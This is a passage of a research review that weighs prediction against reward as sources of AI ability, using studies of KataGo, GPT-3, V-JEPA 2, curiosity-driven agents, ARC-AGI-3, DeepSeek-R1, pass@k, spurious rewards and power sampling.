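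Go programs have a more serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not especially good at Go. It got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, found that KataGo's successors learned to resist the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat them with others.

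KataGo had presumably seen few such rings, because an opponent that played like KataGo would rarely allow one. This is a milder form of the problem Leike and Hutter found in AIXI, whose own behaviour could keep it from the evidence that would correct it. A person who understands capture will see that it works the same way for a ring as for any other shape. KataGo hadn't learned this in a general enough form, despite playing far more Go than any human could. This failure is evidence against the idea that maximising reward produces whatever understanding a task requires. KataGo could win nearly all its games without that understanding. The episode doesn't favour prediction either, because networks trained only to predict also fail on unusual inputs.

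### Base language models

The most impressive systems trained by prediction are base language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained only to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of text. The researchers then gave it tasks by writing a few examples in the prompt, without changing its weights.

Given a few worked sums, GPT-3 answered two-digit additions correctly every time and three-digit ones about 80% of the time. It was not simply remembering the answers, since Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 could also use an invented word correctly in a sentence after reading its definition. Nobody had rewarded it for arithmetic or trained it to learn from examples, but it picked up both because they help to predict text. Silver and colleagues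 expect the same kind of side effect from reward.

But it got only about 10% of five-digit additions right, though the method is the same as for shorter numbers. It also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, even when given examples.

Later base models can do much more, though ordinary sampling can miss some of their ability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a way of sampling from a base model that favors its more probable answers even more strongly. The method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power. With a power of 4, an answer that was 1.5 times as likely as another becomes about five times as likely. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 50% of a set of competition problems with ordinary sampling and about 75% with this method, without any further training. That is close to the 79% solved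 by a version trained with rewards.

This is good evidence that the model had learned more than it showed, but whether it learned this from ordinary text is less clear. Liu and colleagues noticed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the Qwen2.5 base models answer questions best without the usual formatting, which suggests that their developers may have included question-answer pairs in pretraining. Developers now often train base models on selected or artificial text of this kind, some of it written by models already trained with reinforcement learning. Recent base models are therefore a less pure example of training by prediction alone than GPT-3 was.

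In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released *Talkie*, a model that avoids most of this problem. It was trained on English text published before 1931, so its training data can't have included computer programs or a chatbot's answers. When given a few short programs in its prompt, it could occasionally write a new one, though its successes were either trivial or small changes to the examples. In one case the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This is far from competent programming, but it suggests that the model had learned something about undoing an operation and could apply it in a notation absent from its training data.

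A system can predict well without grasping what produces the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted new orbits accurately. They then gave it some data about the forces on the planets and examined the rule it used to fill in the rest. The rule wasn't Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned what orbits look like without learning why. An advocate of pattern discovery can reply that a better learner would have found Newton's law, because it is the shorter description. That may be true, but then the prediction objective wasn't enough by itself, and the network also needed an inductive bias toward shorter descriptions.

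*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle tests for AI, makes the stronger claim that "base LLMs" can only memorise patterns from their training data and interpolate between them. Its evidence is that they still did badly in March 2026 on the foundation's first test, in which the solver has to infer each puzzle's rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. However, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the foundation uses "base LLMs" to mean general-purpose models that answer without extended reasoning. Most of those have been fine-tuned, and often trained with reinforcement learning too. Their low scores therefore show the value of thinking before answering, and don't isolate what prediction can do.

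### Text written by people with goals

The obvious objection to all this evidence is that the people who wrote the text were pursuing goals. A written proof exists because somebody wanted to prove something, checked the steps and threw away the versions that didn't work. Reward may therefore have shaped the data even if the network never received any. Sutton is partly making this objection when he complains that language models mimic people.

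Chess provides a counterexample to the objection that an imitator can never surpass the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next move in records of human games. A network trained on games by players rated at most 1,000 played at about 1,500 when it always chose the move it predicted was most likely. Weak players often find the right move and make different mistakes from one another, so the most popular move tends to be better than the typical player's. But this worked only because the players were trying to win. If they had all been trying to lose, the same training would have produced a network that was good at losing.

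A cleaner test uses data that nobody wrote, such as the patterns produced by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), researchers trained networks to predict different automata, then adapted them to reasoning puzzles and to predicting chess moves. Networks trained on complex automata did better than those trained on very simple or very chaotic ones. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found that a language model learns ordinary text faster if it is first trained to predict such patterns.

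So some of what prediction teaches doesn't depend on anybody's goals. This part seems fairly abstract, like how to keep track of a rule from context. What a language model knows about medicine or law comes from people, and no automaton could have taught it that. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that prediction is sufficient. It is weaker against the claim about share, because a child who learns from books also uses the results of other people's efforts, and we still count it as her learning.

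### Watching first, acting later

Video is a better test than text because most of the motion in it doesn't record what somebody chose to say. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's plan for learning from video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. It learns by predicting hidden parts of each clip from the rest. The system predicts an abstract summary of each hidden part, which the network itself computes, so it doesn't need to guess the position of every ripple on a pond.

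Such training teaches some physics. Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Psychologists test infants similarly, checking whether they look longer at the impossible event. On one such test, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. Systems that predicted pixels did little better than chance, so what a system learns can depend heavily on what it is trained to predict.

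V-JEPA 2 could not act after this training alone, so the researchers froze the network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The second network learned to predict how the summary would change after each movement. The recordings included no rewards or labels for success or failure.

A person then gives the robot a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup on a plate. The system generates many short sequences of movements, predicts a summary of the scene each would produce, and scores each sequence by how close that summary is to the photograph's. It carries out the first movement of the best sequence, then observes the scene again and makes a new plan. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

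Assran and colleagues tried this on arms in two laboratories that hadn't contributed any training data:

| Task | Success with a cup | Success with a box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move it while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and place it | 80% | 65% |

Octo, a system trained to copy people operating robots, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of attempts and the box in 10%. However, V-JEPA 2 had some help. For picking up and placing, the researchers supplied two extra photographs of intermediate stages, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The recordings also show an arm controlled by people with goals, although the system never learned what those goals were.

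V-JEPA 2 is probably the best support so far for the view that most learning can be value-free. The system trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, and it learned nothing from reward at any stage. This value-free learning didn't give it a goal, so a person has to supply one. But that takes only a single picture, provided after all the learning is over, so here the goal does look like an add-on.

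The tasks are modest. A photograph can specify "cup on plate" but not "find out why the sink is blocked", and planning by trying out short sequences gets much harder as tasks get longer.

### Agents with nothing but curiosity

Unlike V-JEPA 2, the agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) chose what they observed. The agent predicts a summary of the next screen, and its only reward is the size of its error, so it seeks out whatever it can't yet predict. The researchers tried this in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and hid the score from the agent.

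The agents often scored well anyway. In 75% of the Atari games, they scored more than an agent pressing buttons at random when they used the better of two ways of summarising the screen. In *Super Mario Bros.* they got through more than ten levels and discovered secret rooms. Two curiosity-driven agents playing each other at *Pong* were not rewarded for winning and learned to keep the ball in play, until the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

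The agents also learned to stay alive, although they received no penalty for dying. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which was already familiar and so earned them little curiosity reward. The researchers didn't tell the agent when a game was over, because it might have learned to survive from that signal alone.

The design of the games makes these results less surprising. Designers put new scenery at the end of a level to reward the player for finishing it, so anyone who wants to see new things has to play well. Burda and colleagues make much the same point. Curiosity would be a poor guide in a game that hid its prizes in dull places. Still, much of the real world is like *Mario* in this respect, since an animal that can cross a river or crack a nut also gets to see more.

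A well-known problem with agents that seek prediction errors is that they can get stuck watching something random. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up a random picture. Suppose the agent's error in an unexplored corridor starts at 10 and drops to 1 as it learns, while its error at the television stays at 8. It will prefer the corridor at first, but once the corridor error falls below 8, it will go to the television and stay there. In the experiment, the television drastically slowed the agents' progress through the maze, although some eventually reached the end.

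### Rewarding progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since around 1990, had already proposed a remedy. An agent should be rewarded for getting better at predicting, and not for being wrong. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2009) he expressed this in terms of compression. Let C(h) be the number of bits the agent needs to store its whole history h. Its reward for learning something is

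r = C(h before learning) − C(h after learning)

where h is the same history both times.

The agent gets no reward for static or a blank wall, as under Kazachenko's measure, because it can't shorten its record of either. Suppose it has a 10,000-bit recording of ducks that it can store in 6,000 bits. If it notices that each duck follows the one in front, and this lets it store the recording in 5,500 bits, it gets a reward of 500.

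Both measurements must use the same history, because an agent that compared today's errors with yesterday's could appear to make progress just by moving from somewhere confusing to somewhere easy. But compressing the whole history again after each lesson would be far too slow, so researchers use approximations. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes an agent with two networks. One predicts the next screen, and the other predicts how wrong an earlier version of the first would have been. The agent's reward is the difference between that predicted error and the first network's actual error. At the television both errors are large and about equal, so the agent gets almost no reward. In a maze with a source of noise, the agent explored more than agents using rival methods, and it scored better than they did in noisy versions of Atari games.

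People appear to do something similar. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten and colleagues let volunteers choose among four guessing games, one of which was random and impossible to learn. The volunteers' choices depended partly on how well they were doing and partly on how much they had recently improved.

An agent that seeks progress avoids the noisy-television problem, but it has the same trouble with trivial patterns and slow problems as Kazachenko's design. So far these agents have mastered games and mazes. Nobody has produced anything like general intelligence from curiosity alone, though the attempts have cost far less than a large language model.

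### Puzzles with no stated goal

ARC-AGI-3, the third of the ARC Prize Foundation's tests, requires a player to discover both how a game works and what its goal is, so at first it looks like a good way to compare the two views. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to get through a series of levels that introduce new mechanics. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

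The paper's description of the player as "never told the objective" is nearly right. The instructions to an AI model include "Your goal is to win", but the model has to find out how to win. It can also see when it has completed a level, which is a rare reward.

The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the player took, squared. A player who takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that finished only the first, and took twice as many actions as the baseline, would score 1/15 of 25%, or about 1.7%. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

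When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. That harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

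ARC Prize observed Astra turning each game into a compact set of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It seems to have discovered patterns and used them to pursue a goal, as both sides would hope. It is very hard to tell which part of its training made this possible.

One reason is that the score depends on more than training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same weights, scored three times as high when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. In a more extreme example from *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness that researchers had built around a few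 of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

Another reason is that developers don't disclose what they trained on. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement in Opus 5. The Decoder suggests that the company could have labelled examples of good play on similar puzzles and then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration, since it developed Opus 5 after the puzzle format was public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but don't prove that it happened.

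The foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier tests. When it checked Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the right colours, but the model hadn't been given them, so its training data probably included many such puzzles.

A model starts with a lot of relevant knowledge even without special practice. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people who thought aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, finds that both people and language models compare the games to familiar things and guess some mechanics before seeing them work. The people got these ideas from a lifetime of handling objects and playing games. The models presumably got many of theirs from pretraining, and reinforcement learning may have taught them when to use these ideas.

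The training signals may also depend on each other, and then the credit can't be divided between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 0 on a test, a network trained only on reward scores 0, and a model trained on both scores 60. Removing either signal brings the score back to 0, so either could be credited with all 60 points. Because developers do the pretraining first, the score will rise only when they add rewards, and observers will naturally credit the rewards. To learn more, researchers have to take one pretrained model, change a single part of its later training, and test it before and after with the same harness on problems it wasn't trained on.

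## Experiments on whether labels and reward add abilities to a pretrained model

Kazachenko holds that answers and rewards are optional add-ons. If so, training a base model on them should only bring out abilities it already has. Researchers can test two predictions of this view. A little further training should improve the model's performance a lot, because the model has little left to learn. The base model should also be able to do whatever the further-trained model can, at least occasionally or with the right prompt.

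### A thousand good answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of labels in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts with good answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves.

People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of the prompts, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, for 65%. LIMA also beat a LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations of several turns, yet it could hold one, and 30 more examples made it much better at doing so. Thirty examples are too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the base model must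 have already learned a good deal about it.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Their evidence is good for tasks like planning a trip or explaining a recipe. It is much weaker for abilities that a base model might lack, because asking people which answer they prefer is a poor test of whether a model can do difficult mathematics.

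Later work has mostly questioned what the hypothesis means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that success with a few examples shows that superficial changes can achieve something, but doesn't show how much of later training is superficial. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), some supporters emphasise how few examples a model needs, others how few weights have to change, and others how much a good prompt can do alone. It proposes a more precise definition based on algorithmic information theory, the field Solomonoff's predictor belongs to. LIMA's claim has therefore lasted as a rough description of how a base model becomes a chatbot, but reasoning is a harder test for it.

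### Reward straight from the base model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran the best-known experiment on reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning right after pretraining, without first being trained on example answers.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded an answer for being correct and for putting the reasoning and the result in the required format. The training method, GRPO, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

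advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. The method can therefore only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally, or comes to do after learning from easier questions.

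R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. Early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% for a single attempt. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. One answer included the words "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", and DeepSeek cited this as a sign that reward alone can produce sophisticated reasoning.

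*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested DeepSeek's base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero did so more often, though its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Reward therefore seems to have strengthened an existing behavior, but this doesn't explain the jump in the score. The base model might have solved many more of the problems with more attempts.

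### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%, while the reward-trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B.

| | Base model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

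With one attempt, the reward-trained model is far better. But in 100 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has an 87% chance of solving B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On the AIME, the reward-trained model solved hardly any problems that its base model couldn't. The base model also gave high probability to the reward-trained model's answers, which suggests it could have written them.

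A correct AIME answer can be a lucky guess. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked from an easier set, and for 5 of 6 from the AIME, excluding one ambiguous case. They saw the same overall trend in programming, where a model can hardly pass all the tests by guessing.

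These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. They leave open whether R1-Zero gained new abilities, because its base model has 671 billion weights and the largest model tested had 32 billion. A high pass@k has limited practical value unless someone can pick out the correct answer among the attempts.

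The same study found that a model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. Training on labels can therefore teach a small model new ways to reason, at least when a stronger model supplies the examples. This goes beyond the formatting that LIMA's hypothesis describes, but it doesn't explain how the stronger model acquired its ability.

### The edge of what a model can do

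*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of task. It reported that longer training let a model solve problems that its base model failed to solve in any number of attempts.

An average can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts as the model went through reinforcement learning. Some became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the overall pass@256 didn't show the gain. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses should mainly affect problems that the base model rarely solves, because training can converge on a wrong approach before the model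 has sampled the correct one. So the pattern that Yue and colleagues found may be partly due to forgetting.

Nobody outside the developers knows in detail what data the models in these experiments were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining small models of 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems that each needed 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

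Reward raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of up to 10 operations. But rewarding the model on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on longer problems. Pass@128 improved even on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped less. These results explain much of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which resemble a lot of pretraining data.

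In a second experiment, the researchers pretrained the model on long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied the number of very short problems they added from another, such as teachers in a school. They then rewarded it on long problems in both settings. When short school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve long school problems. With 1%, it learned to solve school problems of up to 20 operations.

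This experiment is probably the clearest evidence on the add-on view, though its models were tiny and could do only arithmetic. The model gained an ability it lacked after pretraining, so reward did more than bring out existing abilities. But this required a little relevant pretraining.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how making existing steps more reliable could produce such abilities. If a solution has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will get them all right about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model will succeed in 13% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but in practice nobody would have seen it write the whole solution. The solution was "already there" in the sense that its probability was above zero, but the same is true of almost any text.

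### New combinations of old skills

A model might also learn to combine skills it previously used only separately. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued this in 2025 using invented functions that change strings of letters. One function might replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and another might move the first letter to the end. Together they turn "duck" into "vdle". *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of Yuan's functions and tested models on combinations that hadn't appeared in training. Reinforcement learning after supervised training substantially improved performance on combinations of several lengths.

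*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, multiply 3 by 5 and add 7. Models trained with reward learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and to use arrangements of operations that they hadn't met in training. They still had trouble with some lopsided arrangements.

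Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a skill only if the model already has some of it. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of small algebra problems, where each problem uses the previous result. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems when supervised training had included chains of two, but it brought no improvement when supervised training had included only single problems, even though the model had learned to solve every part. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan's results.

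*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that the results of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the model it starts from. On chains of four string functions, supervised training on combinations of functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Without the supervised stage, accuracy stayed below 3% despite twice as many training tokens, because the model too rarely produced correct answers that could be rewarded.

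The choice of rewarded tasks also affects which skills a model learns. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), rewarding separate skills may not teach a model to combine them, but rewarding combined tasks also improves the separate skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined ordinary mathematics problems into pairs in which the second problem required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of single problems raised scores on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

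Reward has been much less successful at producing new kinds of ideas. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at individual mathematical skills, but they usually failed when a problem required two together, and they still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model learned to combine skills in ways it had almost never managed before, but its success rate stayed near zero on new kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths. The paper attributes its better results on combinations to the use of programming tasks, where joining two modules may not require a new idea.

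Combining known skills in a new way can be a real ability. Someone who can add and multiply single digits may be unable to do long multiplication, and we would say she had learned something once she could do it. The advocate of pattern discovery can fairly claim that it supplied the component skills. But Kazachenko describes prediction as working out what happens where known patterns overlap, so he should expect a good predictor to combine its skills without a reward. In these experiments, models often needed reward, worked examples or both to do so.

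### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

The most surprising support for the add-on view comes from rewards that contain no useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with correct rewards and with several bad ones. The gains are on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
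|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Required format only | 13.8 |

A random reward can't teach a model any mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the model or from a side effect of the training method. Shao and colleagues point to the model's tendency to write code while reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with spurious rewards, and doing so was associated with better results.

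They attribute this to a limit that GRPO places on how far each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but it can rise all the way to 1, because that is an increase of only 11%. A rare token with a probability of 0.02 is limited in both directions, to between 0.016 and 0.024. Random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel out, and on average they favour what the model already tends to do.

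The explanation remains disputed, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival accounts. The first is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems it had not seen, only correct rewards brought stable gains. The second is that strong models in general respond to random rewards. The evidence for this is that the limit has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that the limit mainly changes how varied a model's output is. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours the explanation that the model memorised answers, and looks for the parts of the network that retrieve them.

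Whichever explanation is right, most of the surprising results came from one model family, Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues found that the same rewards often failed with Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* also reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training. An experiment on Qwen2.5 can therefore make almost any reward look effective. The 21.4-point gain is good evidence about what that model could already do, but it doesn't show that all reinforcement learning works this way.

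*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how well a model can perform without any feedback about correctness. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers and identical random rewards, so the result depends partly on what each had already learned. Researchers could use the improvement from random rewards as a baseline and credit correct rewards only with the improvement beyond it.

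### Better sampling from the same model

If reward only makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same result. The main attempt at this is Karan and Du's power sampling, which brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B close to its reward-trained version. Their program starts with an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. It then compares the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions and usually keeps the likelier one. After many repetitions, the program tends to produce answers that are probable as a whole.

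Power sampling differs from the common practice of lowering the "temperature", which makes each next token more predictable. Suppose one possible answer begins with A and has a probability of 0.4, while three begin with B and have a probability of 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.4 and 0.6, gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so a low temperature favours B. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so power sampling favours A, which leads to the single most probable answer.

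Much of the improvement, however, came from the simpler method of lowering the temperature, which alone scored 69% on MATH-500, about three-quarters of the way from ordinary sampling to power sampling. In Karan and Du's programming test, power sampling scored 57%, while the reward-trained model, whose reward training hadn't included programming, scored 54%. Their results for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini also favour power sampling, but that model had already been trained to follow instructions, so it wasn't a base model. Power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, although *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by rewriting mainly at points where the model is uncertain.

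Power sampling does worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it with a newer Qwen model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling did no better than always taking the most probable token. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the scores of two Qwen models and a Llama model by only 2 to 4 points, which left them about 8 to 12 points below the scores with reinforcement learning.

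They then let the base model write each answer but replaced its token with the reward-trained model's whenever the two models preferred different ones. This changed about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in an average answer, and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the reward-trained model did, recovered 35% on its own. With the token replacements, the base model solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model.

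The base model evidently had most of the skills needed for these solutions, since it wrote 96% of the text, but it didn't reliably use them at the right points. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most likely token at the positions where reward training had changed it, most of the improvement disappeared. A few hundred token choices can change the course of a whole solution, so changing 4% of the tokens doesn't mean that reward contributed only 4% of the ability.

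### Reward from the model itself

A model can also produce its own reward. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for its confidence, measured by how far its next-token probabilities are from uniform. They report that this matched ordinary GRPO on mathematics and transferred better to programming. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reached a similar result.

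Another method rewards the model for giving its most common answer. Suppose it answers 42 in 40% of attempts, and 36 and 48 in 30% each. Training will push it toward always answering 42, which will raise its accuracy from 40% toward 100% if 42 is correct, but lower it from 30% toward 0 if the answer is 36. The method works when the most common answer is usually right, but it can't detect when that answer is wrong.

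These gains are strong evidence for latent ability, because nobody tells the model whether it is right, but they tend not to last. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), voting and confidence rewards both eventually failed for a general Qwen model learning science. A mathematics version stayed stable with voting rewards but collapsed after about 200 steps with confidence rewards. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that collapse depends partly on the number of training problems, because learning on one affects the others. *Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to avoid wrong majorities by moving the model away from its most common answer before a second vote, and reports better results than earlier methods.

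An outside reward can therefore correct a model that is confidently wrong, whereas rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers can only reinforce those it already tends to give. People face a similar limit when they check their own work without an answer key.

### Reward before the end of pretraining

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* use reinforcement learning on the kind of data that base models learn from, with rewards that depend on predicting the next part of a text. These newer methods don't fit the description of reward as an "add-on", which suggests that it comes later and serves some outside task.

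*RLP* (2025) uses a finer reward. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token, and its reward is how much the thought raises the log probability of the real token. If the token had a probability of 0.2 without the thought and 0.4 with it, the reward is log₂(0.4/0.2), or 1 bit. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward. This reward doesn't require a person to check answers, and it can be given at any point in ordinary text.

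This is reinforcement learning with a value-free objective, much like Kazachenko's measure of predictive gain. But it doesn't fit his description of reinforcement as a task-specific addition, because here the model learns to predict partly through reinforcement.

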